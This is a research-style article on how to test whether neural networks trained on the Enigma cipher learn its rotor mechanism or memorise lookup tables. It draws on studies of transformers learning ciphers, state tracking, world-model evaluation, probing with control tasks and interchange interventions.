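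*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* tried this with simpler ciphers. It trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts that alternated ciphertext letters with their plaintext, using a new random key for each prompt. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, so the model could not have memorised them. The model did slightly better than two simple programs, one that stored the letter pairs in the prompt and another that also guessed unseen letters from their frequency in English.

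The paper concludes that the model had learned a general method of decryption. That seems right, but the method may be little more than a lookup table that the model fills in as it reads the prompt. In a simple substitution cipher, the only rule relating the letters' replacements is that no two are the same, so there is nothing else to learn beyond the table. The Enigma would be a stronger test because its wiring relates the replacements to one another.

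The Vigenère results are more informative because that cipher does have a rule, the repeating key. With 32-letter keys, the model reached 100% once it had seen 32 examples. With fewer examples, it beat the simple programs on English text, but this advantage disappeared when the messages were random letters, so much of its early success came from knowing English.

The paper also tested this model on other key lengths. With 16-letter keys it still needed 32 examples, twice as many as necessary. With 20-letter keys its accuracy never rose much above chance. These results are what we would expect if the model had learned to look back exactly 32 letters, which works for a 16-letter key because it repeats twice in 32 letters, but not for a 20-letter one. A second model, trained on keys of 4 to 32 letters, levelled off at about 70% even with 1,535 examples, although a simple search over key lengths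 reached 100%.

An Enigma model could take a similar shortcut with the stepping. If the right rotor's ring setting never changes during training, the middle rotor always moves at the same point relative to the right rotor's wiring, and a network can learn the wiring and the stepping point as a single fact. Testing the network with new ring settings would reveal this shortcut.

### When a network fails

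A network that fails on held-out rotor states may be unable to represent the rule, or training may not have found it. Greydanus's work does not settle which explanation is right for the harder versions of the Enigma. When he let the rotor order and the rings vary, the network learned too slowly for the computing power he had. Networks with two or three stacked layers also learned too slowly or not at all, even though extra layers should in principle suit a machine that works in successive steps.

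A network can fail to learn a method even when it is large enough to represent it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports that a two-layer transformer given ordinary training on multiplying pairs of four-digit numbers reached less than 1% accuracy. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones, and a 12-layer network did no better overall. The same two-layer design reached 100% when the training examples initially included the intermediate steps and the researchers gradually removed them.

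*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty of the task depends on how the computation is arranged. Multiplication by hand needs only two digits and a carry at each step, but it looks hard when a network has to combine distant digits at once. Similarly, each part of the Enigma only replaces one letter with another, but a network trained only on the keys pressed and the lamps lit has to learn the whole chain of substitutions together.

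*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical result for a task that closely resembles the rotors. A network has to pass a symbol through a chain of permutations that alternates between fixed, hidden ones and ones given in the input. The Enigma likewise alternates between hidden wirings and shifts that depend on the key.

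Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with only log₂ k + 1 layers can represent a chain of k such pairs. They also proved that when the training data contain only full-length chains, the number of examples or the amount of computing needed to learn the task grows exponentially with k. This result covers a broad class of methods that learn from averages over the data, which is roughly how networks train. If the training data also include shorter chains, the growth is only polynomial. In their experiment with four pairs, a standard transformer failed when it trained only on full chains and succeeded when they added chains of one and two pairs.

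The proof does not carry over directly to the Enigma, because the permutations in the proof's task can come in any order, while an Enigma rotor has only 26 positions. Greydanus's network did learn to decipher from complete examples. But the proof still shows that a network can fail to learn a short rule even when it is able to hold the rule and has plenty of data.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Kearns and Valiant, had already shown that the problem isn't limited to neural networks. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encipher a message but only the holder of a secret key can decipher it. An eavesdropper can therefore encipher their own messages to collect as many pairs of ciphertext and plaintext as they like. These pairs are the examples needed to learn decryption, and the secret key provides a short rule for it.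 An efficient method that could always learn such rules from examples would break the encryption.

Kearns and Valiant proved that learning several simple kinds of rule, including small finite automata, is at least as hard as breaking the RSA cipher. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and can give its answer in any form. They call such a problem "fair" because a short rule exists, unlike in the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a long table of random bits. The Enigma also has a short rule, and its control machine does not.

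The theorem means that researchers can't assume a network will find a rule just because the rule is short. An Enigma at fixed settings is a finite automaton, but that alone doesn't make it hard to learn. The theorem concerns the hardest cases in a class and how the difficulty grows with their size, and Rejewski recovered the Enigma's wiring with pencil and paper.

The experiment therefore needs a positive control, in which the same network is trained with extra help. Researchers could begin with a machine that has only a reflector, then add one rotor at a time. Or they could show the network which letter leaves each part of the machine and gradually remove these hints, as Bai and colleagues did with multiplication. The hints must not cover the held-out rotor states, or the network could memorise the answers from them.

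If the network trained with help succeeds on the held-out states and the one trained without it fails, the design can represent the rule, but the network did not learn it from ordinary training. If both fail, the cause is still unknown. The network may be too small, or the help may have been the wrong kind.

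## Checking a model's answers against the laws of the machine

A network's score on held-out rotor states shows how often its answers are right. When many are wrong, an evaluator can learn more by checking whether they still follow the laws that hold for every Enigma. This needs only the model's outputs. Suppose a model takes a start position, the plugboard cables and a text, and returns the ciphertext. An evaluator can find how it encrypts every letter at rotor state AAB by sending 26 one-letter messages from start position AAA, one for each letter. No published study seems to have run these checks on a network, so the Enigma predictions in this section are calculated.

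### Six laws and the models that can obey them

| Law | Query | Exact prediction | What can pass without the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter becomes itself | Press all 26 keys at one rotor state | No key lights its own lamp | A guesser that has learned only this rule |
| Swaps are mutual | Press A, then press the answer at the same rotor state | Lamp A lights | Any list of pairings |
| Outputs differ | Press all 26 keys at one rotor state | 26 different lamps light | Any list of simple substitutions |
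| Cycles are paired | Collect the alphabets at two rotor states and apply one after the other | Every cycle has a partner of the same length | Any list of pairings |
| A cable renames letters | Add a cable between two unplugged letters | Those two letters trade places in the alphabet | A list of pairings, with a swap before and after |
| Carries fall on time | Start just before a turnover and press A repeatedly | The lamps follow the true rotor states | A list of pairings, used in the right order |

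The first four laws hold for any list of involutions without fixed points. By definition, such an involution E leaves no letter unchanged, and applying it twice restores every letter, so its swaps are mutual. E cannot turn two different letters into the same letter, because applying E again would have to give back both. The proof that cycles come in pairs, given with Rejewski's method, uses only the swaps. The control machine, whose alphabets are drawn at random, therefore obeys all four laws although it has no wiring.

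But a model that only guesses will usually fail. If it guesses at random among the 25 letters other than the one pressed, it passes the mutual-swap test one time in 25, and its 26 answers include only about 17 different letters. Fewer than 1% of random scramblings have all their cycles in matching pairs.

These laws are most useful for working out what kind of mistake a model makes. If a model gets only 4% of letters right at some rotor state but its 26 answers form 13 reciprocal pairs, it may have applied the alphabet of the wrong state. The evaluator can check this by comparing the answers with all 17,576 of the machine's alphabets. Two unrelated alphabets agree on about one letter on average, so a complete match identifies the state the model used.

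The cable test can use the machine from the earlier worked example. At AAB with no cables, A is paired with B, and K with W. Adding a cable between B and K exchanges those two letters wherever they appear, so A is now paired with K, and B with W. The other 22 letters keep their old partners. A model that ignores the new cable still gets those 22 right, so only the four affected letters should count. A control machine with a plugboard obeys this law too, so a model can pass by learning what cables do without learning anything about the rotors.

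The carry test can be very short if the evaluator chooses the start position well. The table shows which lamps should light when the operator starts at ADU and presses A four times.

| Letter | True rotor state | Lamp | Lamp without the double step | Lamp if only the right rotor moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADV | E | E | E |
| 2 | AEW | Q | Q | O |
| 3 | BFX | I | E | T |
| 4 | BFY | B | Z | F |

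A model that steps correctly but has stored an alphabet for each rotor state will pass this check. A model trained on the control machine will also pass when judged by that machine's alphabets, because the control steps in the same way as the Enigma.

### A law that depends on a rotor

A stricter test uses the relation from which Rejewski worked out the wiring of the right rotor. The evaluator leaves the plugboard empty and collects the model's alphabets at four successive rotor states, chosen so that only the right rotor moves between them. The evaluator then shifts both letters of every pair forward one place in the first alphabet, two places in the second, and so on, which undoes the turning of the rotor as seen from the keyboard. Combining each shifted alphabet with the next gives three products, and on a real Enigma all three have the same cycle lengths.

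The control machine doesn't follow this law. Two products made from random pairings have the same cycle lengths only about 10% of the time, so ten matches in a row would be very unlikely. The comparison uses only the model's own answers, so a model could pass even if it had learned the wrong wiring, but it would still have learned that one fixed set of wires turns past the keyboard.

A table copied from a real Enigma also passes, because its entries are correct. The evaluator therefore has to use rotor states that were not in the training data, as with the accuracy tests. The law also does not test the middle and left rotors individually, since it treats everything left of the right rotor as a single pairing.

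### Same state, same future

The laws above concern individual alphabets and the order in which they appear. We can also test whether the model's predictions reflect when two histories have led to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* presents two such tests for systems with finitely many states.

The paper begins with a game that shows how misleading next-symbol accuracy can be. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that always gives the seven columns equal probability uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two boards may allow the same next move, and the same twenty moves after that, before their legal moves differ, so a test of only the next move would miss the difference.

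The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and, for continuations that are legal after one but not the other, checks whether the model allows them only where they are legal. Since a language model gives every symbol some probability, the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each symbol in it a probability above 1%.

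"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each model read an origin and a destination and predicted the turns. One set of training routes followed the shortest paths, another followed the shortest paths under simulated traffic, and a third was random.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Passes compression | Distinctions found |
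|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% |

The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but 50% when they looked at whole continuations. The shortest-path model found valid routes 99% of the time, but only 6% of its routes stayed valid when the researchers forced detours by replacing one turn in ten with the legal turn that the model rated least likely.

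The compression test is strict, because a model fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one history but not the other. A model with a good map could therefore score badly because of a few random errors. To check whether this had happened with the random-walk model, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, then drew the map that each set of routes implied. The map from the corrupted routes was much closer to Manhattan. The map from the model's routes had streets running in impossible directions, so random errors don't seem to explain the model's mistakes.

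The results for Othello depended heavily on the training data. The researchers tested the two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained in 2022, one on championship games and one on random legal games. The championship network scored 0% on compression, and the random-game network scored 98%. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, and the random-game network completed 97%. Good players reach few of the possible positions, so a network trained on their games can probably do well without tracking the whole board.

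They also gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time. This shows that a model can solve every puzzle and still fail the compression test, though GPT-4 is now old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

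### The two tests on the Enigma

An Enigma's operator can press any key at any time, so the evaluator has to distinguish the machine's states by which lamps light, not by which moves are legal. For the compression test, the evaluator chooses start positions that lead to the same rotor state. The machine reaches BFX after three keypresses from ADU, and after one from either AEW or BFW. From then on, the same keys must light the same lamps, whatever the operator typed before. The evaluator could ask the model to encipher the same 20 letters after each history and compare the results.

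No probability threshold is needed, because each key has only one right answer. Agreement by luck is very unlikely, since two unrelated alphabets give the same lamp for a given key only about one time in 25. A model can pass with wrong answers if it gives the same wrong answers after equivalent histories. The test therefore checks whether the model treats equivalent histories as the same, regardless of whether it has the right alphabets. A table with one alphabet for each rotor state passes.

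The distinction test is easy if the ring settings never change, since one or two keypresses will usually distinguish two rotor states. It is harder when the ring settings vary. The two machines compared earlier, whose right rings are one letter apart, produce the same output for the first 20 letters, so a model that ignores the ring's effect on the turnover would pass any test of 20 letters or fewer. For such pairs, the evaluator should find the first letter where the outputs differ and make the test message long enough to include it.

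### Teaching the model a new task

A model might treat states correctly in the task it was trained on without using the same structure in other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests this by fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new data. The researchers made many small datasets in which the answer depended only on the underlying state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and checked how that copy answered inputs the dataset left out. If the model has organised its knowledge around the state, each copy should give matching answers to any two inputs with the same state.

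Their main example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion symbols in all. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion depends on its relative position, its velocity and the masses involved. The researchers made 100 datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of those quantities, and fine-tuned the model on each. The fine-tuned model often gave different answers for orbits in similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

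The researchers also asked the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits. Its predictions were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found five different formulas for the model's predictions on five samples, including one in which the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. A simple method that received the true state gave Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

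The Othello results suggest that such models may instead learn only as much about the underlying state as their training task requires. After fine-tuning to draw the board, a network often drew it wrongly, but the board it drew allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the planetary model failed because of how the original researchers had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this only roughly. When they supplied positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal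 representations of the force.

Both networks had learned something true about orbits, but only one had learned Newton's version. This makes the earlier failure less damning, but the original network still lacked the structure it needed for the new task. An Enigma has only 26 letters and a network would see each of them millions of times, so rare symbols shouldn't be a problem. But the network would still have to discover that the letters form a circle.

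A similar test for the Enigma would be to train a network on messages enciphered with reflector B, then fine-tune it on a few messages from the same rotors with reflector C. Every alphabet changes, so a network that had stored the alphabets would have to replace all 17,576, while one that held the rotors separately from the reflector would have to learn only the reflector's 13 new wires. To someone who knows the rotors, each keypress reveals one of those wires, and it would take about 41 random keypresses on average to reveal them all.

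A neural network would need far more than that, because fine-tuning is an inefficient way to solve puzzles. The useful comparison is with a second network trained only on the control machine's alphabets. If the Enigma network learns reflector C from a small fraction of the data the second network needs, and does well on rotor states missing from the new messages, it is probably reusing what it learned about the rotors. The test would also work for a network that had learned one of the many equivalent wirings, because it too would have to change only 13 pairs.

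### Long messages

Another common test is to give a model longer inputs than it saw in training. Greydanus's network, trained on 14-letter messages, worked to some extent on longer ones. With the Enigma, we can predict exactly where a model should fail. Starting from AAA, the middle rotor moves at letters 22, 48, 74, 100 and 101, and the left rotor first moves at letter 101. A model that had learned everything except the double step would get the first 100 letters right and then drop to about 4% accuracy, while one that had learned a few wires wrongly would make mistakes throughout the message.

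A model can also fail a length test for reasons that have little to do with the machine. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to find how many examples different networks need for tasks that involve keeping track of something. In one task, the network read a series of numbers and had to give the running total on a clock after each one, much as an Enigma lights a lamp after every key. With a five-hour clock and up to 20 numbers, an LSTM needed 80 examples and a transformer needed two million.

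Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested the networks on series twice as long as the longest in training. LSTMs that answered after every number scored 100% on clocks of up to 15 hours. Transformers scored at or near chance in every version of the task. The researchers also compared how much data one network needed to learn all the lengths with the total needed by separate networks, each trained on a single length. Learning the lengths together saved transformers little or no data, which suggests that they learned a separate method for each length.

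A transformer's failure on 28-letter Enigma messages after training on 14-letter ones is weak evidence that it has memorised alphabets. It may have learned the wiring perfectly but be unable to track the rotors past the 14th letter. The evaluator can separate these explanations by choosing the start position. In a message starting at AAA, letter 101 is enciphered at rotor state BFX, but the machine also reaches BFX at the first letter of a message starting at AEW. A model that gets that first letter right but letter 101 wrong has the correct alphabet for BFX and has failed to track the rotor position over the longer message.

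### Why the Enigma avoids the hardest state tracking

Transformers are known to be weak at state tracking, the general ability to keep up with a changing situation. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain why in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, using the example of five objects that are repeatedly rearranged. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it answers. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no such network with realistic numerical precision can work out the objects' final order for every number of rearrangements. The three researchers also prove that the same limit applies to several newer designs that look recurrent, including Mamba.

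The experiments agreed with the theory. A single-layer recurrent network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects for series of every length tested, while transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the series grew. Transformers and Mamba also needed more layers for an easier kind of rearrangement that the theory doesn't rule out.

An Enigma avoids this difficulty because its rotors move in the same way whatever the operator types. A model can therefore calculate the rotor state from the start position and the number of letters, without following the states in between. From AAA, the right rotor at letter 100 is at 100 modulo 26, or 22, which is W. The middle rotor has moved once for each complete 26 in 100 + 4, which is four times, so it is at E and the full state is AEW. For any longer message, the 16,900 states of the full cycle can be numbered in order, and the model only has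 to add the number of letters to the number of the start state, returning to the beginning when it passes the end.

Merrill and colleagues also prove that when a system changes in the same way at every step, the effect of many steps is a power of one fixed matrix, which a highly parallel computation can find. The obstacle that applies to rearranging five objects is therefore absent, although a transformer may still not learn the computation.

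*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how a program changes its variables, which gives a rough idea of how hard the Enigma's stepping is. The easiest tasks set each variable once, and the next ones overwrite existing values. Harder tasks calculate a variable's new value from its old one, for example by adding 5, and the hardest swap values between variables. The Enigma's rotor stepping belongs with the additions, and is an especially simple case because every step is the same.

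The researchers trained six types of network with 275 million parameters on series of up to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, handled additions perfectly even at the greatest lengths. Transformers didn't generalise fully to longer series of additions, and they didn't completely learn swaps even at the lengths they were trained on. Current commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier tasks. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text.

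At shorter lengths, the best models can track swaps if they write out their reasoning. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested ten models on lists of up to 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five of the 1,000-swap lists right, and four models got none, though five lists are too few to rank the models closely. Sonnet typically wrote about 28,000 tokens of reasoning for each list. Reasoning made a clear difference in a separate test, where a smaller open model correctly answered 3 of 100 questions about just two rearrangements without visible reasoning and 96 with it.

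Even a network that tracks swaps correctly may not follow them one at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers trained to combine rearrangements and found two methods. Some networks combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results, and so on. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar method to choose among the rest. The researchers found no evidence that any network simulated the sequence step by step.

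A model's success on long Enigma messages is therefore weak evidence that it could track a chess game or the variables in a program, where each change depends on the text. To test that, researchers would have to alter the machine. For example, they could make certain keys swap two of the army's five rotors, counting the two left in the box. Working out which rotors were in the machine would then be the same problem as following five people as they swap rooms.

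## Comparing a model's internal workings with the known machine

Besides checking a model's answers, researchers who have its weights can record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and compare them with what happens inside the Enigma at the same moment. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for an Enigma network, so this section's predictions for the machine are calculated.

### What to look for

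The machine in the earlier worked example has rotors I, II and III, all rings at A and no cables. When the operator presses A from start position AAA, the rotors move to AAB and lamp B lights. The table lists the information a model would hold if it worked the same way, and shows whether a model that stored an alphabet for each rotor state would also need it.

| Quantity | Value here | Needed by a stored table too? |
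|---|---|---|
| Offset of each rotor (the p − r in the formula) | 0, 0 and 1 | yes |
| Carry signals, which make the middle and left rotors move | both off | yes |
| Letter leaving the right rotor on the way in | C | no |
| Letter reaching the reflector | F | no |
| Letter leaving the reflector | S | no |

Finding the rotor offsets inside a network would show that it keeps track of the machine's position. This would rule out a table indexed only by start position, but not one indexed by rotor state. The letters between the stages are better evidence, because only a model that applies the rotors one after another needs to compute them all. A network that had learned the right rotor's wiring and stored a pairing for everything to its left would need the C that leaves the right rotor, but not the F or the S.

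### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from a model's internal activity. To look for the right-hand rotor's offset, researchers would run the network on many messages, record its activity at each letter and label each record with the true offset. They would then train the probe on some records and test it on the rest.

A high score can be misleading, because the probe also learns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed how much this can matter by probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, and comparing the results with a control task. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them.

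| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but were more selective on the second.

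Probing a network trained on the Enigma requires control tasks designed for that machine. The letter leaving the right rotor depends only on that rotor's offset and the key pressed, so there are 676 combinations. A control task would give each combination a random letter. A linear probe on a network the size of Greydanus's, which has 3,000 numbers in its memory, has 78,000 weights and could probably memorise many of the 676 random letters. If the probe did nearly as well on the random letters as on the real ones, we would learn very little about the network from its success.

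The letter reaching the reflector depends on all three offsets and the key pressed, which have 456,976 possible combinations, far too many for 78,000 weights to store one by one. If a linear probe could read this letter at rotor states left out of the probe's training, the network would almost certainly be computing it. The equivalent wirings described earlier do not affect this test, because they shift every letter between two rotors by the same number of places and the probe learns the shifted code.

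### Changing a quantity inside the model

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change that information while the network is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can predict every letter of the new output for the Enigma, whereas for most systems they can predict only roughly what should happen.

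Suppose the researchers have found where a network encodes the right rotor's offset. They run the network at AAB, raise the encoded offset from 1 to 2 and change nothing else. The network should behave as if the machine were at AAC, the next rotor state.

| Rotor state | Pairs |
|---|---|
| AAB | AB CQ DM EF GX HI JS KW LP NY OT RV UZ |
| AAC | AD BJ CR EL FK GW HP IO MY NQ SX TZ UV |

The two alphabets have no pair in common, so a network would get all 26 letters wrong if it ignored the change and all 26 right if it used the offset as the machine does.

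The researchers could make the change by copying the encoded offset from another run, which is called an interchange intervention. The other run should have different middle and left rotor positions. At MPC, for example, the right rotor also has an offset of 2, and pressing A lights U. If the researchers copy only the right rotor's offset from MPC into the run at AAB, pressing A should light D. The original run gives B and the MPC run gives U, so the network can produce D only by combining the new offset with the old positions of the other rotors. If the researchers copied too much, they would see U.

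Researchers can test a carry signal in the same way. Starting from AAA, the second press of A normally lights D. If they switch on the middle rotor's carry at that keypress, the state becomes ABC and H should light instead. The same test could show whether the switch-like unit that Greydanus plotted in 2017 was related to turnovers.

But a network that stores a table with one alphabet for each rotor state could also pass these tests. Raising the offset would make it look up the next alphabet, which would also give the correct output. Researchers can rule this out by choosing changes that lead to rotor states held out of the network's training. They can also change a letter between two stages of the encryption, since a table has no intermediate stages.

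| Run | Key | Letter leaving the right rotor | Letter coming back to it | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At AAB | A | C | E | B |
| At AAC | A | D | J | D |
| At AAB, with the D copied from AAC | A | D | J | T |

In the last run, the D goes through the middle rotor, left rotor and reflector and comes back as J. The right rotor, still at offset 1, then turns J into T. Neither of the original runs gives T, and neither alphabet pairs A with T. If a network gave T here, and the right letters in many similar cases, its results would be hard to explain without a separate step for the right rotor.

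A network might also keep two copies of the offset, one for the way in and one for the way out. Raising only the first copy would again turn A into T, but T into F instead of A. Letters would no longer swap in pairs, so this kind of mistake would be easy to recognise.

### Why a correct model can fail the check

A network can compute the right letters by a different method and still fail any of these checks. For example, it might work out the offset again at each stage from the start position and the number of letters. Changing one copy of the offset would then have little effect, because later stages would not use it. The network might also calculate the rotor positions directly from the letter count, and so have no carry signals to find.

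The network could also store 26 shifted versions of the right rotor's wiring and choose among them. The offset would then be represented by which of 26 separate switches is on, so adding a fixed amount to some number in the network would not change the offset in a meaningful way, but copying the switch settings from another run would. If the network treated the left rotor and reflector as a single unit, a search for the letter passed between them would find nothing, even if the network generalised perfectly to new positions of the other rotors.

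A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. A failure shows only that the network does not do the particular computation the researchers looked for in the place where they looked, so they should try equivalent computations before concluding that it has memorised its data. But someone who tries enough locations and encodings may find one that works by luck. To guard against this, researchers should choose the location and encoding using one set of rotor states and report the result on another.

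### Trying the methods on networks with known answers

If a probe or an intervention finds nothing in a trained network, the method may have failed. Researchers can check this by applying the method to a network whose workings they already know.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One example computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. One layer marks each x, and the next averages the marks. The layers pass information as lists of 14 numbers. Twelve of these describe the input and the other two hold the mark and the average, so we know what a probe should find.

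Trained networks often represent more quantities than they have numbers to hold them, so the quantities overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Lindner and colleagues imitated it by compressing the activity of compiled networks into fewer numbers. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary information, and their less important quantities overlapped.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argued in *INTERPBENCH* that compiled networks were still too unrealistic for a fair test, because most of their weights are zero. They published 86 transformers trained to follow known procedures, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. During training, they made the same interchange interventions on each network and its known procedure, and penalised the network whenever the two gave different results.

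An earlier form of this training changed only the parts of the network that were assigned to the computation. Gupta and colleagues point out that other parts can then do some of the computation undetected. In their example, a small network computes 3x + 2, and the assigned part passes every check even though two other parts also affect the answer. Their stricter version also changes the unassigned parts and penalises the network if its answer changes. The same problem could arise with a trained Enigma network, so researchers should also change the parts they believe are irrelevant.

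Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare automatic methods for finding which parts of a network do a task. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, whereas earlier work on networks without known answers had not settled which was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of measuring it, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version was about as good as ACDC. Someone who had used only the basic form might have mistaken the method's errors for faults in the network.

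Researchers could test a method for examining a model's internal workings on two hand-built Enigma networks. The first, a positive control, would pass each letter through the rotors and reflector in turn. It would use a 676-entry table for each of the six passes through a rotor and a 26-entry table for the reflector, or 4,082 entries in total. The second, a negative control, would look up each answer in a single table of 456,976 entries, indexed by rotor state and input letter. The two networks would give identical answers to every message, so the method could tell them apart only by looking inside. It should find the letters passed between stages in the first network but not in the second.

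Tracr could be a starting point, but the compiler simplifies programs by merging some consecutive steps that each act on one symbol at a time. If it merged the seven stages of the Enigma, the positive control would become the negative one. Researchers would have to check that the stages are still separate in the finished network, or build them themselves.

Researchers should then repeat the test with more realistic networks. Gupta and colleagues' training method could produce one that follows the Enigma's steps. An ordinary network trained on the control machine would be a realistic table network, because that machine has no short rule. Ideally, the person applying the inspection methods would not know which network was which. Someone who guessed would label all of ten networks correctly only about one time in a thousand.

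### Procedures that researchers have recovered

Inspection has worked for models trained on some systems that resemble the Enigma. A linear congruential generator uses a short rule to produce random-looking numbers. It multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue such sequences and tested them on values of a and c not in the training data.

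A small example shows the trick that the transformers found. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, the sequence starting from 0 is 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1, and then it repeats. In binary this is 000, 011, 010, 101, 100, 111, 110, 001. The last digit repeats every two numbers, the middle digit every four and the first every eight. The last two digits of each number can therefore be copied from the number four steps earlier, which leaves only the first digit to work out.

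A single-layer transformer learned to do this for m = 2,048. Its attention, which fetches information from earlier in the sequence, went mainly to the number 2, 4, 8 or more places back, always the largest power of two available. Accuracy rose in steps at exactly those positions. When Tao and colleagues blocked all but the strongest attention link, the model still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

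Other models were tested on values of m that were absent from their training data. They split m into its prime factors, and different attention heads (units that each fetch their own information) handled different primes. For m = 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², disabling the head for 7 destroyed the model's predictions of the base-7 digits. Its predictions of the base-2 and base-3 digits got worse but stayed above chance. Another head estimated m from the largest number so far. When the researchers copied that head's output from a sequence with m = 1,024 into one with m = 2,048, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024, as it should if it used the estimate. Copying other heads' outputs never had this effect.

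These models also show why a failed check proves little. They had learned a general method that suits a transformer better than the rule as written, so someone who looked for a step that multiplies by a and adds c might not have found one, and could have wrongly concluded that the models had memorised sequences. They learned this method late, and early in training could handle only sequences that repeated soon enough to copy. The models that had to handle new values of m began to do so when they learned to predict the longer sequences. Tao and colleagues could not fully explain how these models compute the higher digits.

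Permuted generators are harder to predict because they scramble each number and discard some of its digits before outputting it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that a model needs to see about ½√m numbers before it can predict the next one with over 90% accuracy. That is 128 numbers for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². For the plain generators, the requirement grows only as the fourth root of m. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, has m = 2¹²⁸, so a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers if the trend continued that far.

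Training was also a problem at the larger sizes. For m = 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch was only 4% accurate at the 640th number after 75,000 steps. Models that started with the weights of a model trained on m = 2¹⁸ avoided this stall and became much more accurate. Mixing in a few sequences from a smaller generator helped further. These results support the earlier suggestion of training an Enigma network first on a machine with fewer rotors.

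Tao and Barkeshli looked inside a model trained on 8-digit binary outputs and found that it sorted its 256 possible inputs into 18 groups. The groups depended on the lengths of the runs of zeros, not their positions, so 00001111 and 00011110 were in the same group. This makes sense because the generator rotates the digits. But the grouping describes only how the model represents its input, and they say that a full account of how it makes its predictions is still missing.

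Inspecting a model that breaks ciphers has also partly shown how it works. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer to solve simple substitution ciphers in English without the key. It could solve new ciphers after training on about 1,500 different ones, but not after training on 1,000. The models that failed to generalise fitted their training data faster, which suggests that they had memorised the keys.

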